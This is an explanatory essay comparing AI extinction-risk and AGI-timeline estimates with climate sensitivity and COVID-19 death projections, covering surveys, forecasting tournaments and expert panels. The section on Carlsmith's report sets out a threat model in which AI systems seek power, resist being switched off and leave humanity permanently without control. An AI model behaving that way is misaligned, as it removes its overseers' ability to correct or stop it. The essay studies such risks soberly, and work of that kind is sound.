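# How AI risk and timeline figures differ from climate and pandemic figures

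## What the figures are and why they are compared

People who warn about climate change, pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) all use headline figures, such as a number of degrees, a death toll, a percentage chance of catastrophe or a year. A headline figure is a single number or date that circulates without its original conditions and range. Climate scientists have produced and defended such numbers for decades, and epidemiologists had to do the same quickly in 2020. Figures about AI reached a wide public later. Readers naturally interpret them by comparison with the older ones, but how well that works depends on what the numbers mean.

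A newspaper might report that the world is heading for 2.9°C of warming by 2100, that COVID-19 would have killed 510,000 people in Great Britain if left unchecked, or that AI has a 5 percent chance of causing human extinction.

The warming figure comes from *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (Hausfather, 2026), an explainer for the website Carbon Brief. CMIP7 is the seventh round of a project in which climate modelling groups around the world run their models on the same assumptions about future emissions. Hausfather ran the seven new emissions pathways through a simple climate model. For the pathway in which governments keep the policies they had in 2025, the middle result was 2.9°C above the 1850–1900 level, and 90% of the model runs fell between 2.2°C and 3.9°C. The pathway's designers warn against treating it as the most likely future.

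Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*, a report that Imperial College London issued on 16 March 2020, calculated a death toll of 510,000 if the government took no measures and nobody changed their behaviour. Ferguson and colleagues called that situation unlikely, and wrote elsewhere in the report that people would very probably change their behaviour without being ordered to. McCartney, Leyland and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling COVID-19 against inequalities*, give the range around the 510,000 as 410,000 to 550,000.

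The 5 percent is the median answer to a survey question. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023 and asked some of them how probable it was that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question therefore also covers outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control of their future. The median answer to a differently worded question was 10 percent.

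### Forecasts, projections and how to check them

The first two figures are conditional projections and the third is a forecast. A forecast is a statement of what will happen, with all uncertainties included, while a conditional projection is a statement of what would happen if stated assumptions held. The distinction is less sharp than these definitions suggest, because forecasters also make assumptions. Runge, Shea and colleagues (2024) explain in *Scenario design for infectious disease projections* that forecasters include their doubts about those assumptions in the forecast. Someone making a conditional projection fixes a few assumptions and usually leaves open how likely they are.

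A scenario is a described set of such assumptions about the future. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, says in its *Annex II Glossary* (2022) that scenarios are "neither predictions nor forecasts". One scenario in a set often serves as the baseline, against which researchers measure the effect of an action or policy. The epidemic in which nobody acts to slow the spread is a baseline in this sense. Ferguson and colleagues compare it with epidemics in which sick people stay at home or schools close, and the differences show what each measure might achieve. The 2.9°C pathway serves as a similar baseline for climate policy.

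The question behind the 5 percent figure set no baseline. Each respondent had to guess how far governments would regulate AI and how well safety research would go, then give a single number. Two researchers who agree on every technical point could answer differently because one of them expects governments to step in. For the same reason, nobody can work out from the 5 percent how much any particular policy would help. Other AI surveys have asked differently. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) collected estimates from 272 experts of the chance of catastrophe under business as usual and again with "pragmatic mitigations" in place.

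It is possible to turn projections into a forecast. Runge and colleagues describe the recipe: choose scenarios that together cover the important uncertainties, give each one a probability, and take the weighted average. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which reports a panel survey from May and June 2026, supplies numbers to try it on. The median expert there put the chance that AI causes a catastrophe by 2100, one that kills more than a tenth of the world's people within five years, at 2 percent if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid. Imagine one person who holds both views and thinks that slow and rapid progress are the only possibilities. With P for probability, that person's forecast is

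P(catastrophe) = P(slow) × 2% + P(rapid) × 10%

which gives 6 percent if the two are equally likely and 9.2 percent if rapid progress has a 90 percent chance. Most of the movement comes from the weights. The designers of the CMIP7 scenarios decline to supply any, so nobody can extract a forecast of warming from their scenarios alone.

All the AI numbers in that calculation are subjective probabilities, which express how strongly a person believes something will happen. The usual alternative is to count outcomes in a reference class, a set of similar past cases. An insurer, for example, estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that no reference class exists for extinction by AI, and that the numbers people offer instead are guesses that look more rigorous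 than they are. Grace, the survey's lead author, partly agrees, and says in *Expert Survey on Progress in AI methodology* to treat the answers as rough estimates. But Grace adds that every policy decision already rests on somebody's guess about the future, and that the guesses of many informed people may be better than the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision.

Checking the guesses against what happens could settle such a dispute. That requires resolution, the point at which people can mark a forecast right or wrong by an agreed rule. The rule has to be exact, so it can exclude events closely related to the forecast. The 2026 panel gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, shortly after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign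 nationals' access to two models from the AI company Anthropic. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released the models.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, and measuring it takes many resolved forecasts. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about one in twenty of the events they rate at 5 percent will happen. None of the three headline figures can be cleanly checked against an outcome. The 2.9°C figure could be tested only if governments left their policies unchanged until 2100. Britain brought in restrictions within days of the Imperial report, so the actual death toll could not confirm or refute the 510,000 figure. The survey question behind the 5 percent figure sets no deadline, so the event can never be ruled out, and if it does happen, there may be nobody left to record it.

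Epidemiologists have faced this problem in practice. *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* evaluates only forecasts, on the grounds that projections are much harder to score fairly. *Informing pandemic response in the face of uncertainty*, which evaluates a large American projection effort, separately assesses whether the scenarios' assumptions held and whether the models were well calibrated when those assumptions held.

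### Chances and dates

AI figures come in two kinds. The first, informally called p(doom), is a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. The second, an AI timeline, is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, often artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is roughly AI that matches people at most or all cognitive work, though definitions vary.

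The climate and pandemic figures above are estimates of amounts, such as degrees of warming or numbers of deaths, under given conditions. A p(doom) is the probability of a harm specified in advance, but people don't always specify the same harm. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that "doom" may mean existential catastrophe, extinction or permanent disempowerment, and it lists individual estimates from under 0.01 percent to 99.9 percent. Some of that spread is real disagreement about AI, but some is probably due to people defining "doom" differently.

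AI timeline figures have closer counterparts in climate and pandemic research than AI risk figures do. Hausfather puts the crossing of 2°C at around 2050 in the current-policy scenario, and Ferguson and colleagues expected daily deaths to peak after about three months. Temperature records and death registers show when these events happen, but no instrument detects the arrival of AGI, so the wording of the question has to define it. Grace and colleagues asked when unaided machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and separately when they could do so for every *occupation*. The pooled answers gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. The 2047 date is also conditional on science continuing without major disruption, while the 2116 date is not.

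A timeline has one advantage over a p(doom), because its date can pass while the people who gave it are still around, and everyone can see when it does. Its weak point is the definition of what is supposed to arrive by that date, whereas the greater difficulty with a p(doom) is determining whether it was right. A timeline alone also gives no information about harm.

### Why people compare them

The best-known comparison is a single sentence, without figures, that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published on 30 May 2023. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", and named pandemics and nuclear war as other risks that threaten whole societies. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic,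 and professors who study pandemics and climate change. According to the Center's *Statement on AI Risk*, the purpose was to open up discussion and make it common knowledge that many experts shared the worry.

The sentence is about priority. It does not equate the chance of an AI catastrophe with that of a pandemic, and it does not mention climate change. The press release's headline went further than the signatories had by describing the risk as "on Scale with Nuclear War", which is a claim about size.

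A second reason to compare the figures is that, in all three fields, people have repeated them without their conditions. Modellers built the highest of the old emissions scenarios as worst cases. According to Hausfather, people habitually presented these as likely outcomes, and part of the apparent fall in projected warming since then only corrects that habit. In Britain, Neil Ferguson told a parliamentary committee on 25 March 2020 that deaths were unlikely to exceed 20,000, which looked like a retreat to anyone who remembered only the 510,000. The fact-checking site Truth or Fiction (2020) checked the news report behind one claim that he had backed down, and found that he was describing a country with restrictions on movement in force. McCartney and colleagues report that 20,000 had been the best estimate for a fully mitigated epidemic in the original modelling, nine days earlier.

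Reports of the AI survey dropped its wording in much the same way. *Largest Survey Of AI Researchers*, on the entertainment website BroBible, reported a 5 percent chance that superhuman AI will cause human extinction, without mentioning disempowerment. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a more careful source, also leaves it out when it cites a 2023 survey for a mean "extinction risk" of 14.4 percent within 100 years. That figure matches the mean answer to another version of the same survey's question, which also included disempowerment. One survey can therefore yield 5 percent or 14.4 percent, depending on whether the writer picks the median or the mean.

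*Redefining pandemic preparedness* reports that Marc Baguelin, a co-author of the Imperial report, complained at a modelling workshop that people use "forecasts" for projections, scenarios and reasonable worst cases alike. The Imperial report probably added to this confusion by using the verb "predict" for an epidemic its authors thought unlikely to happen.

AI figures share many problems with climate and pandemic figures, but the same remedies may not work for all of them. *Notes from the other existential risk*, written by a climate practitioner, describes how many people came to see the 1.5°C target as a cliff edge, although the science described many thresholds at different temperatures. It suggests that people may be starting to see AGI dates the same way. It also lists differences between the two risks, such as climate change having billions of emitters while advanced AI has a handful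 of leading companies.

### When a lesson transfers

A lesson from one field applies to another only if the feature that made it true in the first is also present in the second. The advice to trust forecasters with a good track record works for elections because elections recur and each one ends in a count. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that a few elections would expose a shared bias toward incumbents among forecasters. COVID-19 forecasts could also be checked repeatedly against new data. Human extinction does not recur, so the advice fails for p(doom). It may partly hold for timelines. Grace and colleagues also collected dates for 39 narrower tasks, most of them expected within ten years, and forecasters can build a track record on those, though skill at predicting these milestones may not carry over to AGI.

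How many lessons pass the test depends on five claimed differences between AI figures and climate and pandemic figures. The most familiar claim is that climate and pandemic figures come from models, while AI figures come from people's judgment. The second and third are that climate researchers share a common set of scenarios and have a standing international body that assesses their evidence, while AI forecasters have neither. The last two are that AI figures take longer to resolve, if they resolve at all, and that publishing them affects the outcome differently, partly because some of the people who issue them are building the technology.

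## How climate and pandemic figures are made

Climate scientists and epidemiologists calculate their figures with models, but the figures also depend on decisions people make at four points. They decide what the model represents, choose the numbers that go into it, weigh several models or kinds of evidence against each other, and settle on the range they publish. Some of these decisions barely change the result, while others can triple it.

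### Climate sensitivity

How far the world warms for a given rise in carbon dioxide depends mainly on climate sensitivity, the long-run warming that follows a doubling of carbon dioxide. *An assessment of Earth's climate sensitivity using multiple lines of evidence* (Sherwood, Webb and colleagues, 2020) traces the modern estimate to a 1979 American report, which gave a range of 1.5°C to 4.5°C without a probability. In 2013 the IPCC used the same range but gave it a probability of at least 66 percent. The IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report (2021) compared four kinds of evidence and narrowed the range to between 2.5°C and 4°C.

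One of them is an account of the physical processes. Doubling carbon dioxide reduces the heat that the Earth loses to space by roughly 3.7 watts per square metre, according to *Beyond the hockey stick*, a review of research on past climates. The surface then warms until the planet again loses as much heat as it absorbs. Feedbacks determine how much warming that takes. Warmer air holds more water vapour, for example, which traps more heat, and melting ice uncovers darker surfaces that absorb more sunlight. The IPCC's best estimate corresponds to an extra heat loss, after all feedbacks, of 1.3 watts per square metre for each degree of warming. Dividing the first number by the second gives

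3.7 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 2.8°C

or 3°C at the half-degree precision that the IPCC uses. If the extra heat loss were only 0.8 watts per degree, the answer would be 4.6°C, and if it were 1.8 watts, 2.1°C. An error of the same size therefore matters about twice as much in the upward direction, which is one reason why scientists find high values hard to rule out.

Clouds are the largest source of uncertainty about climate sensitivity. Low clouds are too small for global models to simulate directly, so modellers have to choose simplified formulas to represent them. The models' sensitivities have not converged after decades of work, and their range was wider in the generation available for the Sixth Assessment Report than in the previous one. Modelling groups also adjust or discard versions that perform badly, and the IPCC warns that this may change a model's sensitivity, "whether intentionally or not".

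Scientists can also compare the warming since the nineteenth century with the heating that caused it. But the record is short, and nobody knows exactly how much of the warming has been masked by air pollution, which reflects sunlight. Researchers handle these problems differently and get very different answers from the same period. *An observation-based scaling model for climate sensitivity estimates and global projections* lists published ranges as far apart as 0.9–3.2°C and 2.1–7.1°C.

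Past climates had time to settle, so they avoid part of this difficulty. For Sherwood and colleagues, the last ice age provides the strongest evidence against a climate sensitivity above 4.5°C, because a climate that sensitive would have cooled more than the traces of that period indicate. The weak point of using past climates is that feedbacks may have had a different strength when the climate was different, as *The radiative feedback continuum from Snowball Earth to an ice-free hothouse* discusses.

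Lastly, researchers combine models with observations. They look across many climate models for a link, called an emergent constraint, between each model's sensitivity and something measurable, such as warming since the 1970s. They then use the real measurement to infer the real sensitivity.

The IPCC summarised each kind of evidence separately before combining them. It uses "likely" to mean a chance of at least 66 percent and "very likely" to mean at least 90 percent.

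| Evidence | Best estimate | Likely | Very likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical processes | 3.4°C | 2.5–5.1°C | 2.1–7.7°C |
| Warming record | 2.5–3.5°C | above 2.2°C | above 1.8°C |
| Past climates | 3.3–3.4°C | below 4.5°C | above 1.5°C |
| Emergent constraints | 2.4–3.3°C | none given | 1.5–5.0°C |
| Combined | 3°C | 2.5–4.0°C | 2.0–5.0°C |

The IPCC scientists set the limits in the last row by reasoning from the evidence rather than by formula, though they noted that they could combine the evidence with formal statistics. They found broad support for the lower limit of 2°C, including from physical processes and the warming record. The upper limit of 5°C matches the one from the emergent constraints, which already involved a judgment. Several of the underlying studies had upper limits as low as 4°C, but the IPCC scientists widened the range because the method was new and the studies reused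 the same models. They had little direct evidence for the "likely" range and set its ends about halfway between the best estimate and the "very likely" limits, at 2.5°C and 4°C.

The IPCC scientists also excluded one group of studies, which concentrated on tropical low clouds and had typical estimates of 3.5–4°C, because its results would be wrong if the models misrepresented any other feedback. Unlike earlier IPCC reports, the Sixth Assessment Report gave no direct weight to the sensitivities of the large climate models. Scientists had already used those models to interpret the other evidence, and many of the models share computer code, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems.

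Sherwood and colleagues did carry out the formal calculation, so their results help show how much these decisions mattered. Their 66 percent range, 2.6–3.9°C, is almost the same as the IPCC's, and their 90 percent range, 2.3–4.7°C, is somewhat narrower. When they changed their assumptions to test the result, the top of the 90 percent range rose as high as 5.7°C. The choices therefore hardly affect the middle of the range but can move its top by a degree. The IPCC cites this calculation in support of its own upper limit, so the comparison is not an independent check. The calculation also required expert judgment, which Sherwood and colleagues call unavoidable. They say that any allowance for unexpected errors in the evidence is ultimately subjective.

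The IPCC projected global temperature with simple models that it had constrained to agree with its assessed range of climate sensitivity. A different decision about that range would therefore have changed the projected warming for every emissions scenario.

### Asking experts about ice sheets

Estimates of how far melting ice will raise the sea depend much more on judgment. The abstract of *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (2019) refers to "severe limitations" in ice-sheet models' ability to predict. *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC*, by Lempert, Lawrence and colleagues, explains that the IPCC uses the term "deep uncertainty" for situations in which, among other things, experts cannot agree on the right model or probabilities. For climate sensitivity, IPCC scientists considered adding a further allowance for deep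 uncertainty but decided that the agreement between different kinds of evidence made it unnecessary.

The IPCC treated poorly understood processes separately when it projected sea level rise. *Global mean sea level likely higher than present during the holocene* reports an IPCC projection of 0.55–0.90 metres by 2100 in a scenario with fairly high emissions, counting only processes that scientists can model with medium confidence. It also reports a separate projection, for a scenario with still higher emissions, that includes low-confidence processes and gives a 17 percent chance of a rise above 1.61 metres.

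In their 2019 ice-sheet study, Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues used expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities or ranges from specialists. They held workshops in Washington and near London with a total of 22 ice-sheet researchers. For Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica in turn, each researcher estimated how snowfall, meltwater and the flow of ice into the sea would change if the world warmed by 2°C or by 5°C. For every quantity, they gave a middle value, a low value that they thought the true figure had a 5 percent chance of falling below, and a high value that they thought it had a 5 percent chance of exceeding. The researchers also judged how closely the quantities would move together, which matters because the worst outcomes occur when several ice sheets lose ice fast at the same time. Bamber and colleagues found that allowing for these links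 raised the estimates by roughly 15 percent.

The researchers' opinions were weighted using their answers to 16 calibration questions, which had the same format and known true answers. Someone who judges their own knowledge well should find about 5 percent of the true answers below their low values and another 45 percent between their low and middle values. Only eight of the researchers came close enough to this pattern to receive any weight, and two of those eight together received 58 percent of the total.

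With 5°C of warming, the weighted answers put the ice sheets' contribution to sea-level rise by 2100 at 51 centimetres, with a 5 percent chance of more than 178. With 2°C, they put it at 26 centimetres, with a 5 percent chance of more than 81. All four figures include 7.6 centimetres for ice loss continuing at its 2000–2010 rate. After adding the other causes of sea-level rise, Bamber and colleagues found that a total of more than 2 metres by 2100 was within the 90 percent range for high emissions.

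The weighting changes the result only slightly. Giving the same eight researchers equal weight raises the figure from 178 centimetres to 187. Using only the best scorers in one workshop changes it more, to 206 centimetres for the European panel and 165 for the American one. A harder problem is that the calibration questions test people on facts that someone already knows. Bamber and colleagues report that in earlier elicitations, experts' scores on some calibration questions were a good guide to their performance on others, but nobody can yet test whether the same skill extends to predicting how Antarctica will behave in 2100.

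### The calculation behind 510,000 deaths

Ferguson and colleagues calculated the figure of 510,000 deaths for Report 9, the Imperial College paper of March 2020. They adapted a simulation they had developed to plan for influenza pandemics. It distributes simulated people across the country according to population density and assigns them to households, schools and workplaces using census and other official data. The virus then spreads from person to person in these places and in the wider community. The researchers set the contact rates so that about a third of infections happened at home, a third at school or work, and a third elsewhere.

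The main input for the spread is R0, the average number of people whom one infected person infects when nobody is immune. Ferguson and colleagues took a value of 2.4 from the early growth of the epidemic in Wuhan. In the simulation, 81 percent of the population then caught the virus. The structure of the model affects this number. In the simplest textbook model, where everyone mixes at random, the share z of people who are eventually infected satisfies

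z = 1 − e^(−R0 × z)

and an R0 of 2.4 gives 88 percent. The Imperial share is probably lower because people in the simulation keep meeting the same relatives, classmates and colleagues, many of whom have already had the virus.

The other important input is the infection fatality rate, the share of all infected people who die of the infection, which Ferguson and colleagues put at 0.9 percent. Great Britain had about 64.5 million people, so a short calculation comes close to the simulation's result:

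64.5 million × 0.81 × 0.009 ≈ 470,000 deaths

The missing 40,000 probably come from rounding and from the ages of the people infected in the simulation, since the risk of death rises steeply with age.

Report 9 openly based several of its inputs on opinion. It assumed that 30 percent of hospital patients would need critical care, citing a personal communication from one professor, and that half of those would die, citing "expert clinical opinion." These numbers affected the estimates of hospital demand but not of total deaths, because the report set the death rate among the remaining patients so that the total matched the overall fatality rate of 0.9 percent.

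The accuracy of the death toll therefore depends on the accuracy of the 0.9 percent fatality rate. If everything else stays the same, a rate of 0.5 percent gives about 260,000 deaths and a rate of 1.5 percent gives about 780,000. Ferguson and colleagues had adjusted the 0.9 percent figure from an analysis of early cases by many of the same researchers. Green points out in *Should infectious disease modelling research be subject to ethics review?* (2023) that this analysis was still a preprint that had not been peer reviewed, and that it drew on deaths in China, six flights from China and a cruise ship.

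The range of 410,000 to 550,000 deaths that other writers quote as the uncertainty around 510,000 comes from changing R0 between 2.0 and 2.6, with the fatality rate fixed. Report 9 gives an interval of 0.4 to 1.4 percent for the fatality rate, which by the short calculation implies anything from 210,000 to 730,000 deaths. The report's advice depended less on these assumptions than the headline figure did. Ferguson and colleagues found that the relative effectiveness of different policies changed little when they varied R0 or used fatality rates between 0.25 and 1 percent.

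### A second model

Davies, Kucharski and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 cases, deaths, and demand*, projected a lower toll for an epidemic without control measures. They worked at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine and, like the Imperial team, advised the government in February and March 2020. Their model divides each county's population into age groups, rather than simulating individuals, and calculates how many people in each group are susceptible, infected or recovered. They pooled early studies of R0 and ran the model 200 times, drawing a new value each time from a distribution centred on 2.7.

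| | Imperial College | London School |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 64.5 million (Great Britain) | 66.4 million (United Kingdom) |
| Share infected | 81% | 85% |
| Infection fatality rate | 0.9% | 0.63% |
| The three multiplied | 470,000 | 356,000 |
| Published deaths | 510,000 | 350,000 |
| Published range | 410,000–550,000 | 170,000–480,000 |

The lower fatality rate accounts for the whole difference, since the London School model has slightly more people infected. Both teams estimated the risk of death largely from the same early outbreak in China, so the gap shows how much depended on how they adjusted those data for age and undetected infections. The London School's published range is wider because it covers a wider spread of R0 values. It probably still understates the uncertainty, because the 200 runs differed in R0 and in when the virus reached each area, but apparently not in the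 risk of death at a given age.

Neither total is a worst case. Both teams left out the extra deaths that would follow if hospitals ran out of beds, although both expected demand for critical care to exceed capacity many times over.

### A projection repeated as a prediction

The figure of 510,000 deaths was a baseline that assumed no control measures and no change in people's behaviour. Three years later, Green complained that none of the report's predictions of deaths came true and referred to policy "based on erroneous projections". Green quotes the report's phrase "in an unmitigated epidemic" but still judges the figure as an unconditional prediction, even though Britain imposed restrictions.

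Green's other objections are stronger. Nobody outside the team reviewed Report 9 before Imperial College published it, and the report did not include the model's code. *CovidSim Report 9*, by Ferguson, Nedjati Gilani and Laydon, has since provided files that reproduce the report's tables, and an independent checking scheme has certified them. That addresses the worry that the team ran the model incorrectly, but only new data could show that the fatality rate was right.

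### How measurement corrected the inputs

Researchers soon began testing blood samples for antibodies, which reveal past infections that nobody had noticed. They could then divide the number of deaths by a realistic number of infections. *Estimating effective infection fatality rates during the course of the COVID-19 pandemic* describes an early survey in the German district of Heinsberg. The survey gave a fatality rate of 0.41 percent, based on only eight deaths up to 20 April 2020, five weeks after Report 9. An analysis that pooled studies from many places arrived at 0.68 percent, with a range of 0.53 to 0.82. The top of that range is about one and a half times the bottom, compared with three and a half times for Report 9's interval. Putting the pooled values into the Imperial calculation gives 355,000 deaths, with a range of roughly 280,000 to 430,000.

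Not everyone accepted the pooled value. Ioannidis (2020), in *Infection fatality rate of COVID-19 inferred from seroprevalence data*, found a median of only 0.27 percent across 51 locations, with estimates ranging from zero to 1.63 percent. Much of this variation is real, because the rate depends on who is infected. *Assessing the age specificity of infection fatality rates for COVID-19* estimates the rate at 0.004 percent for people under 35 and 28.3 percent for those aged 85 or over. No single average therefore applies everywhere. Britain's fairly old population would have given it a higher rate than many of the places Ioannidis examined.

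The average also hides errors in the rates for particular ages. Report 9 used a fatality rate of 9.3 percent for everyone aged 80 or over. The later analysis found 8.5 percent for people aged 75 to 84 and more than three times that for older people, so Report 9 probably underestimated the danger to the very old. But its general pattern across age groups matched later data well. When McCartney and colleagues used the report's fatality rates to divide the 510,000 deaths among age groups, the resulting age distribution closely resembled that of people who died in England and Wales between March and June 2020. Researchers could test this part of the calculation even though the projected total depended on a condition that never held.

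Far more evidence about the COVID-19 infection fatality rate eventually became available than existed in March 2020. *Variation in the COVID-19 infection–fatality ratio by age, time, and geography* uses 718 antibody surveys from 36 countries, all from before vaccination began in the places surveyed. By then the rate was changing. In England it fell by more than 90 percent in every age group between early 2021 and February 2023, according to *The real-time infection hospitalisation and fatality risk across the COVID-19 pandemic*. When a measured input goes out of date, projections that use it have to be redone.

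Correction has been slower in climate science. According to the IPCC, the physicist Knut Ångström argued in 1900 that extra carbon dioxide could not warm the planet because the air already absorbed all the heat it could, and scientists took half a century to understand why this was wrong. More recently, some climate models appeared with sensitivities above 5°C. IPCC scientists found that most of these models simulated more warming since the 1970s than was observed. This gave the scientists an empirical reason to doubt the high values, though it did not rule out any single model.

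Climate and pandemic figures contain a good deal of opinion, but unlike bare opinion, they have separate parts, most of which scientists can measure. Someone who thinks 510,000 is too high can say which input is wrong, replace it with a better one and recalculate the total. Two scientists who disagree about climate sensitivity can find out whether they differ over clouds, air pollution or the last ice age, then look for observations that would settle the matter. The ice-sheet estimates are the closest to pure opinion, because nobody can check them for decades. But the experts gave separate numbers for snowfall, melting and ice flow, which glaciologists can compare with what the ice sheets do in the meantime.

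## How AI risk and timeline figures are made

AI risk figures resemble the ice-sheet estimates more than the figure of 510,000 deaths. Most come from asking people for a probability, either of the whole catastrophe or of each step towards it. Forecasters ask people for timelines too, but they can also extrapolate from measurements of the computing power that goes into AI systems and the length of the tasks they complete. A timeline therefore usually relies more on measurement than a p(doom) does, although somebody still has to judge what amount of computing power or length of task would correspond to AGI.

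### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, the research group that ran the survey by Grace and colleagues, asked about timelines in two ways. It gave some respondents three probabilities and asked by what year AI would have each chance of reaching a milestone. It gave others three years and asked how likely AI was to reach the milestone by each one. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that analysts then fit a curve to each person's three answers and combine the curves, and that both steps require judgement. The 2047 date for machines that can do every task is the year when the combined curve reaches 50 percent.

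The wording of the question greatly affected the answers. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should also be able to take over every occupation. Yet the date for occupations was 2116, 69 years later than the date for tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the American research organisation RAND, says the date is later because full automation also requires companies to use the machines. But AI Impacts' definition required only that people could build such machines. More probably, respondents pictured different things when they read "task" and "occupation".

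In the 2022 survey, the two dates were 2060 and 2164. About a year later, researchers gave dates 13 and 48 years earlier, 2047 and 2116. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys. AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers again in December 2024. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that their median date for AI solving a famous open mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

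### Tournaments and expert panels

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to get more considered answers with its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* describes how 169 people spent four months forecasting threats to humanity. About half were experts and the rest were superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records on geopolitical questions. The organisers rewarded participants for accuracy and for giving reasons that improved other people's forecasts.

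The median AI expert put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. Few participants changed their minds over four months of argument. The AI experts also disagreed among themselves, with a quarter of them at 0.25 percent or below and another quarter at 12 percent or above.

The groups were much closer on whether AGI would arrive. The superforecasters gave a 75 percent chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2100 that AGI exists, and the AI experts gave 87 percent, though only five AI experts answered. The eightfold gap on extinction therefore probably comes from different views of what happens after AGI arrives, and a better timeline wouldn't close it. These forecasts all predate ChatGPT, which was released a month after the tournament closed.

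The institute now surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The estimates of 2 and 10 percent for an AI catastrophe by 2100, under slow and rapid progress, come from this panel. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* also gives the median expert's estimates for earlier dates, which are 1 and 5 percent by 2050 and 0.08 and 1 percent by 2030. The tournament's 3 percent and the panel's 10 percent don't show a trend, because the tournament's figure is for extinction and the panel's is for the deaths of a tenth of humanity.

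The superforecasters were slightly more pessimistic than the experts about smaller disasters. They gave a 70 percent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, while the experts gave a 62 percent chance.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* gives much higher numbers for the near future. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and then answer again. In late 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries took part in up to three rounds. They considered 24 kinds of AI risk and, for each one they knew about, divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm. When they assumed business as usual, their average probability of a catastrophe by 2030 was at least 10 percent for 18 of the risks. The highest average, 21.5 percent, was for AI systems with dangerous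 capabilities such as deception and weapons design. It fell to 12 percent when the experts assumed pragmatic mitigations.

A "catastrophe" in this study could be far smaller than in the standing panel's question. A million deaths were enough, or $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. The panel's question about 50 deaths or $100 billion is a fairer comparison. The median expert there gave a one in four chance that such an event would come by 2031 if it came at all, so the chance by 2031 is

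62% × 25% ≈ 16%

for AI-caused disasters of every kind together. The Delphi experts gave more than that to several single risks, although they were using a threshold of a million deaths instead of 50. They may have had the damage to democracy in mind. But people could also nominate themselves for the study, and the organisers acknowledge that those who do so may be more worried than other experts. Bamber and colleagues gave no weight to most of their ice-sheet researchers after testing their calibration, whereas the Delphi organisers took a plain average.

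### Splitting a catastrophe into steps

Some AI risk figures are published as one person's estimate, without the reasoning behind it. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance that AI leads to human extinction at 10 percent or more, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Someone who thinks the number is too high cannot tell from it where they and Nanda disagree.

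In the 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith divides one route to catastrophe by 2070 into six premises, which makes such disagreements easier to locate. He counts an AI system as seeking power if it acquires resources or influence, or resists being switched off, in ways that nobody intended.

| Premise, supposing that the ones above it hold | Probability |
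|---|---|
| Developers can affordably build AI that plans, understands its situation and outperforms people at important work | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% |
| Building a version that never seeks power is much harder than building one that does but still looks attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power in very damaging ways | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost control | 40% |
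| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Because each probability assumes that the earlier premises hold, the chance of all six is their product:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

The result depends heavily on the two 40 percent premises. Lowering both to 20 percent gives about 1 percent, and raising both to 80 percent gives about 21 percent. The short calculation behind the 510,000 deaths has the same form, and a wrong fatality rate changed its result in the same way, but researchers could measure that rate within months.

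Observations could reduce the uncertainty about most of Carlsmith's premises, some more easily than others. Tests of what AI systems can do bear directly on whether capable systems are feasible, and spending shows how much companies want them. Developers could gauge how hard it is to build safe systems by checking whether a fix for bad behaviour still works in unfamiliar situations and in more capable systems. Records of real incidents would show how often systems in use seek power.

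It is harder to find out whether people would regain control in time. How well people contained smaller failures would provide some evidence. The standing panel's members disagreed about a similar point in 2026, when some expected early disasters to lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. The 95 percent is largely a value judgement about how bad it would be if humanity lost control, so observations could hardly change it.

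The premises that are easiest to measure have limited influence on the overall estimate. Certainty that capable AI is feasible and in demand would raise it only from 5 percent to about 10 percent. The rest depends on whether developers can make such systems safe and whether people can stop them, and the evidence on both is thinner. In 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10 percent. Both estimates cover only catastrophes in which AI systems seek power, which excludes, for example, a war fought with AI-designed weapons.

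### Extrapolating from measurements

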